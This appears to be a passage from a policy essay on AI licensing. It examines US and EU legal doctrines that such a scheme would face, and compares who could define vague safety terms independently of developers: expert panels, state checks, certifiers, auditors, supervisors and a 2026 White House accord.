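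An agency also needs clear authority to license AI. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs explicit permission from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from interpreting "best system of emission reduction" to include a shift from coal to other sources of electricity. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI licensing would fare in American courts, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that the doctrine would apply, and they conclude that no existing agency has the necessary power. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, exists to secure supplies for national defence rather than to restrict products.

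### When an agency applies or changes its criteria

Even an agency with clear authority must not act in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. It has to examine the evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts support its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test to the Reagan administration's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Officials had concluded that drivers would detach the belts but had not considered requiring airbags alone, so the court sent the decision back to the agency.

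An agency may change its policy under the same test. It must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old one. These rules would apply to a revision of the 10-point limit for help to novices, and the agency would have to give the fuller explanation if developers had spent a year designing for the old limit.

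The closest case to an AI licence may be one about flavoured e-cigarette liquids. Their makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which depends on whether a product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Two companies complained that the agency's guidance had not required any particular kind of study, yet the agency refused their applications largely because they lacked strong studies comparing flavoured with tobacco-flavoured products. An appeal court agreed that the agency had misled them, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance. The agency had also called marketing plans critical and then not read the companies' plans, and the justices sent that point back for reconsideration. An agency can therefore keep wide discretion after issuing guidance, at least if the guidance avoids firm promises.

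European judges likewise have the final say on what EU law means, but they rarely overturn a complex scientific assessment unless it contains an obvious error. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which the EU had adopted against the advice of its own scientific committee. The judges ruled that politicians may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice. The Commission would therefore need its own evidence to overrule an AI panel.

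No court appears to have ruled on the American government's decisions to hold back AI models in the summer of 2026. Officials lifted the order against Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI agreed to its delay. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because Congress exempted the 2018 export-control law, the probable basis for the order, from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. Anthropic couldn't have argued that the order was arbitrary and capricious, only that it violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

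### Whether the requirements must be public

EU law gives the public a strong claim to see technical standards. The first step was *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that swelled under a Dublin building and cracked its floors and walls. The contract referred to a harmonised European standard, and an Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court of Justice held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it and published its reference, and products that followed it gained legal advantages.

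Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling copies, so the ruling threatens their finances. Later in 2024 the two main international bodies, ISO and the IEC, sued the Commission over access to European standards based on their work. If they stopped sharing material, European committees would have to write more of the standards themselves, and the committee for the AI Act is already late. The ruling is good for developers, because they shouldn't have to buy the definition of a term that decides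 whether they can sell their models.

In the United States, an appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that government rules had incorporated. The Freedom of Information Act also generally stops agencies from using an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Both protections are weak against a secret AI threshold. The Act exempts properly classified material, and officials can give a developer notice by showing it the threshold in private, without telling its competitors or the public.

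### Licensing as a limit on speech

Every doctrine discussed so far treats an AI model as a product, but developers may argue that it is speech, a question the Supreme Court has not decided. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not model weights, because people don't read them. They also expect a model's output to be protected as the user's speech. Still, they urge lawmakers to plan for strong First Amendment protection.

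American courts distrust prior restraints, such as a requirement to get permission before speaking. A licensing scheme for speech normally needs clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts are much less tolerant of undefined terms in such schemes than under the intelligible-principle test. In 1943 the Supreme Court let the FCC license radio stations in the "public interest". But in 1969 it overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister who had led a civil rights march without a permit, because officials in Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse permits on loose grounds such as "public welfare" and "morals".

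The example clause requires the applicant to show that its model is safe, and this burden of proof is a bigger problem than the clause's vocabulary. Mark and Scher describe licensing as placing that burden on the applicant, but they also recommend that the government have to justify a denial. An agency might do both by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and then defending any refusal in court. That would work if a trial had shown that the model helps novices, but it would be much harder if the evidence were thin, which is when licensing is supposed to protect the public.

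The safeguards are unnecessary if a court finds that the scheme doesn't depend on what the speech is about. A rule against models that copy themselves to other computers might qualify, but a test for weapons instructions probably would not, since it concerns particular content. For such a test, the government would have to prove that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which Mark and Scher think it could do. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher consider biological weapons an easier case than loss of control, which some judges might find too abstract.

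A developer with a licence has stronger rights than an applicant. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. An AI company could also expect a hearing before a suspension, except in an emergency. Courts have long let officials seize diseased food and hear the owner's objections later. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless renewed, so that developers don't acquire a permanent entitlement.

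### How long it takes to write a rule

Mark and Scher see slow procedure as the largest legal obstacle to licensing. Before an American agency can issue an important rule, the White House budget office may review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may review the final version for another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, which takes 268 days by the steps Mark and Scher list. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a compute threshold could be twice as high as intended by the day it takes effect.

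Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", and according to a 2012 count, they issued about a third of rules without it. But judges interpret the exception narrowly, and one blocked the federal Covid mask requirement on public transport partly because the government had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from public comment and budget-office review. That would save months, but it would remove the stage at which outside scientists can point out that a test doesn't work. A short comment period with a fixed deadline would keep most of the benefit.

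Guidance is faster to issue than a rule, because interpretations and general statements of policy don't need public comment. But guidance doesn't bind anyone. If an agency published the novice trial as advice and then treated it as compulsory, it could be sued for making a rule without the proper procedure.

### A version of the clause that would probably survive

These rulings suggest the following odds for different versions of the example clause:

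| Feature | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Open terms with a stated purpose and a list of factors | Likely to survive, unless a court treats the model as speech | Likely to survive if the legislation makes the political choices |
| Agency has no express power to define the terms | Judges choose the best reading | The Court of Justice chooses, but leaves technical assessments alone |
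| Panel advises and the agency decides | Safe if the panel follows the committee rules | Safe |
| Panel decides and nobody can overrule it | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
| Fines based on a reading announced afterwards | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
| Secret threshold | Possible if properly classified | Hard to defend |

An American legislature could reduce the risks by rewriting the clause like this:

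> An applicant receives a licence if it protects the model with *state of the art* safeguards and shows with *high confidence* that the model, with its safeguards off, gives no *substantial* help toward a mass-casualty weapon. The agency may define these terms by regulation, considering the severity of the harm, the help available elsewhere, the reliability of the evidence and the cost of safeguards. It must consult an expert panel, publish the panel's advice and its own reasons, and decide within 90 days. In court, the agency must justify a refusal.

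The additions leave the three terms as open as before, but they settle what "the model" means, give the agency the power to define the rest, and allow it to consider cost, which *Whitman* might otherwise forbid. The panel can influence every decision but makes none of them. An EU version would give the Commission the power to define the terms and would put the acceptable level of risk, or at least a way of choosing it, in the legislation.

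The last sentence is there in case a court decides that releasing a model is a form of speech. Its drawback is that the agency would have to defend a refusal even when the developer's tests were too weak to prove anything. Congress could leave the sentence out and rely on Mark and Scher's view that weights are not speech, but if they are wrong, a court could suspend the licensing scheme while dangerous models await release.

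## Who else could define the terms, and who is independent

The redrafted clause gives an expert panel influence over every decision, which is useful only if the panel is independent of the applicants. Independence is hard to arrange in a new field because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, earn fees from them, or need their permission to study a model closely. A panel full of these people may share the developers' interests, but it may need some of them to understand the evidence.

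Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), thought this was the usual outcome, because a firm gains a lot from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to notice. It can happen without bribery, because an official who hopes to work in the industry, or who hears only from its engineers, may sincerely come to share its view.

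Employees who act for the state face more direct pressure. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House committee investigating the 737 MAX, 39 per cent of those who answered reported possible undue pressure. In AI, outside reviewers depend on companies for access. METR published its October review of Anthropic's risk report, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

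### The experts who judge food additives

For decades, American food law has let applicants choose their own experts. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to get the FDA's approval for food additives, but exempted any substance that qualified experts "generally recognize" as safe. Legislators had ingredients like salt and vinegar in mind. The regulations define "safe" as a reasonable certainty, in the minds of competent scientists, that the intended use does no harm. The exemption therefore uses a term that is open to interpretation, much like "high confidence", and requires scientists to agree, as the Statement on Superintelligence does.

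The FDA at first tried to check the exempt substances itself. In the late 1960s, researchers found that cyclamate, an exempt sweetener, caused cancer in rodents, and President Nixon ordered a review of the whole list. According to *Secret Ingredients*, the agency reviewed 422 substances, then moved to voluntary petitions with public comment. In 1997, short of staff, it proposed a lighter process in which companies could choose whether to notify the FDA at all. If a company did send a notice, the FDA would usually reply that it had "no questions", while stating that it had made no determination of its own.

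Neltner, Alger and Maffini (2013), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, examined who had made 451 of these safety judgements between 1997 and 2012. Employees of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of them, and employees of a consulting firm it had hired made another 13 per cent. Panels made the remaining 64 per cent, but the manufacturer or its consultants had picked the members, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts.

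A manufacturer never has to rehire an expert who said no, so the busiest experts are unlikely to be the strictest. An expert may well be busy because of good work, though. *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, in NutraIngredients-USA, quotes a defender of the system who said the critics "should be pleased" to find someone so experienced, a former editor of a respected journal, on so many panels. The study it covers didn't test whether any of the additives were harmful.

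The FDA responded in 2017 with draft guidance recommending that companies disclose conflicts, avoid standing panels and keep the people who organise a panel from sitting on it. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found no difference between the panels before and after the guidance. They judged that none of the later panels followed it. Seven people held 46 per cent of the panel seats. Two of the three researchers had worked on the 2013 study. The guidance was still a draft at the time, so companies may have been waiting for the final version, and they had little reason to hurry because it would not be binding.

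Both studies cover only the notices that companies chose to send. Matouskova and colleagues cite an estimate that companies have cleared at least 1,000 other substances without telling the FDA. Tara flour, a plant protein, reached the market without a notice. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained it, and the manufacturer named the flour as the cause. The FDA concluded two years later that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption.

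In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to clear their own ingredients. The agency's milder proposal of August 2026 would make the notices compulsory (Masterson 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). Officials have since stressed that qualifying substances would still need no approval before sale (Sherman 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The change would end the secrecy, but manufacturers could still choose the experts. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* argues for treating food more like medicine, which would return the decision to the agency.

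An applicant who picks the experts can get a favourable answer even if every expert is honest. In the example, only three of the nine invented panel members thought the applicant had shown safety with 95 per cent probability. If the applicant could choose a panel of three, it would choose those members, and they would vote unanimously for the licence. A panel of three drawn by lot would have a 1 in 84 chance of having the same members.

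Financial ties also predict how experts vote when the agency chooses them. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members of drug panels. Members without financial ties backed the company's drug about 52 per cent of the time, while members whose only tie was to that company did so about 63 per cent of the time. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such tendency. The payments may not have caused the votes, since companies may hire people who already like their products. Still, an AI agency that can't find enough experts without ties would do better to accept someone who advises several developers than someone who advises only the applicant.

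### Developers write the terms and the state checks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has companies write the first draft of the definitions. The law defines a catastrophe with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model could contribute to one. The developer must publish these thresholds in a safety framework, follow that framework, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

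*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design the precautions and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The study recommends that California go further by building up its capacity to evaluate models, making sure it hears about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

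The main objection is that a company can promise very little. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for ignoring its framework, but not for writing a lenient one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for companies above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. If the example clause worked this way, "substantial" would mean something different for each applicant. That would be a poor basis for a licence, although a public panel could learn a lot by comparing the definitions.

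The study also illustrates how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an agency would find few experts with no past or future link to a developer.

### Certifiers that compete

Dean Ball, the adviser who joined OpenAI, had earlier proposed a more radical alternative. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to opt in, and to which body. If a developer met that body's requirements, people harmed by customers' misuse of its models could no longer sue it for that harm.

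Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several approaches should compete because nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI. The certifiers would examine each company as a whole, because models now change almost weekly and a licence for one version soon goes out of date. They could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might break competition law if they shared it directly. The government would oversee the certifiers and could withdraw their authority.

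Certifiers would compete for customers, however, and the customers are the companies they judge, so certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the financial crisis, since the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Ball includes safeguards against competition to be lenient, but they depend on officials who can tell a lax certifier from an efficient one, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Protection from lawsuits adds to the problem, because it is worth most to the developer whose models are most likely to cause harm.

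### Auditors who see confidential evidence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that much of the important evidence is secret, often for good reasons. They want outside auditors to see it and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, security, decision records and models used only inside the company.

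They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which is roughly the best that anyone does today, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor gets more confidential access and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. An agency could use this scale to help interpret "high confidence" by naming the level of audit that an applicant needs, though a thorough audit can also find that the evidence for safety is weak.

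Companies would normally choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues recognise the risk to independence, and want auditors to disclose financial ties, accept standard terms that keep companies from shopping around, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. Auditors also need criteria to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on similar grounds, because it lists outside audits as one obligation among others but leaves out prerequisites they depend on.

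### Supervisors inside the firm

Government supervisors work on the premises of large American banks, where they read internal documents and tell managers what to fix. They spend their time interpreting open terms such as "safe and sound". *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that AI needs the same approach because no other form of regulation can control the risks without losing the benefits. It concedes that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability. It would therefore use them only where nothing else can work, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can succeed.

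A supervisor sees problems long before an applicant files a dossier, but may not act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Strictness also depends on who supervises. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study traced the gap mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy, and found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it.

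### An agreement with the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which Trump called morally binding. It calls on developers of frontier models to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

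Supporters see an advantage in cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left questions open. The schedule is quick, as the companies have promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

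The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor. "Independent" is also undefined, so the companies decide what it means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of definitions a critical gap, because one developer could hire a rigorous auditor and another a firm that had helped design the controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, but the point is still valid.

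The minimum standards could outlast the accord. If Congress later required "state of the art" safeguards and an agency took that to mean common practice, the agency would probably look first at what these six companies were already doing.

### How the arrangements compare

| Who defines the terms | Expertise | Independence from developers | Speed | Accountability | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
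| Public expert panel | Good, but needs access | High if it excludes people with ties | Months to years | Published reasons, courts | Taxpayers |
| Developers, with state checks | Highest | Low for the terms, higher for the checks | Fast | Lawsuits over broken promises | Developers |
| Competing certifiers | Potentially high | Low if developers choose them | Fast | Government can withdraw authority | Developers |
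| Outside auditors | High, but few exist | Depends on who hires them | Weeks to months | Weak unless someone inspects them | Developers |
| Resident supervisors | Grows with time on site | Good at first, may erode | Fast | Weak, because most of the work is secret | Taxpayers or a levy |
| Voluntary accord | High | Low | Fastest | Reputation only | Developers |

An agency could combine these arrangements. A public panel could define "substantial", auditors could check the applicant's evidence, and supervisors could watch what happens after release. Developers would still share their knowledge with the panel, as industry does in the Seville groups on emissions, and would supply evidence, but they wouldn't vote on what that evidence had to prove. This would cost more than any single arrangement, and the agency would need enough skilled staff to notice when an auditor had missed something.

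### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

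Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

An AI agency could copy the whole package. Developers would pay into a fund, and the agency would assign auditors by lottery and repeat some of their tests. If it repeated one test in five at random, an auditor who falsified three would have about a 49 per cent chance of being caught. Repeating tests works better for attacks on a filter than for judgements about whether a safety case is convincing, which nobody can remeasure. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, whereas with only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, a lottery may keep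 choosing the same few.

Some evidence supports inspecting the auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after these inspections began, a sign that they trusted the figures more.

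Disclosure, probably the most popular safeguard, has a weaker record. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An agency should still collect disclosures, since it can't exclude conflicted experts without knowing who they are, but it shouldn't assume that a declared conflict is harmless. Voluntary guidance brought no visible improvement in the food-additive panels. Waiting periods between jobs are sensible, but they are supported more by evidence of the problem than by tests of whether they work.

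All these measures concern independence from companies. A panel also needs protection from politicians, which is harder to provide because American courts require that an official be able to overrule the panel and dismiss its members, and that official could use those powers to intimidate it. Fixed terms of office and published advice would at least make any interference visible.

### Power over who may build

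Some critics think licensing is dangerous whoever defines the terms. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He says a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to guarantee it is safe in all of them, so a law that demands safety ends up controlling who may build and use the technology. In his view, the licensed companies and the government keep full access to the strongest models while everyone else gets a restricted version or nothing, and this gap matters more as AI becomes more powerful. Howard would regulate harmful uses and keep development open. Ball shares some of this worry and doubts that any group should have absolute control over something so powerful.

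Undefined terms make the danger worse, because an official who wants to punish a critic can always rule that the evidence falls short of "high confidence". The American decisions of summer 2026 showed how much a government can do even without a licensing law. Established developers can also exploit vague terms by persuading the panel that only the kind of expensive safeguards they already own are good enough.

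The alternative also has drawbacks. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models now, so power is already concentrated, and a law against harmful uses would apply to a mass-casualty weapon only after somebody had tried to make one. Howard's argument is therefore strongest against a broad AI licence. A licence that covered a single danger and exempted models too weak to pose it would not affect most developers.

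Under the redrafted clause, the agency judges a model with its safeguards off, so a developer couldn't publish the weights of a capable model that contained too much knowledge about weapons, or sell access to it through its own website, however good its filter. Developers who publish weights and those who sell access would both have to remove the knowledge itself, which a large company can better afford to do. Written reasons and appeals protect applicants from arbitrary refusals, but they don't help people who end up depending on two or three licence holders. Legislators would have to address that dependence separately, for example through competition law or a duty to serve customers on equal terms.
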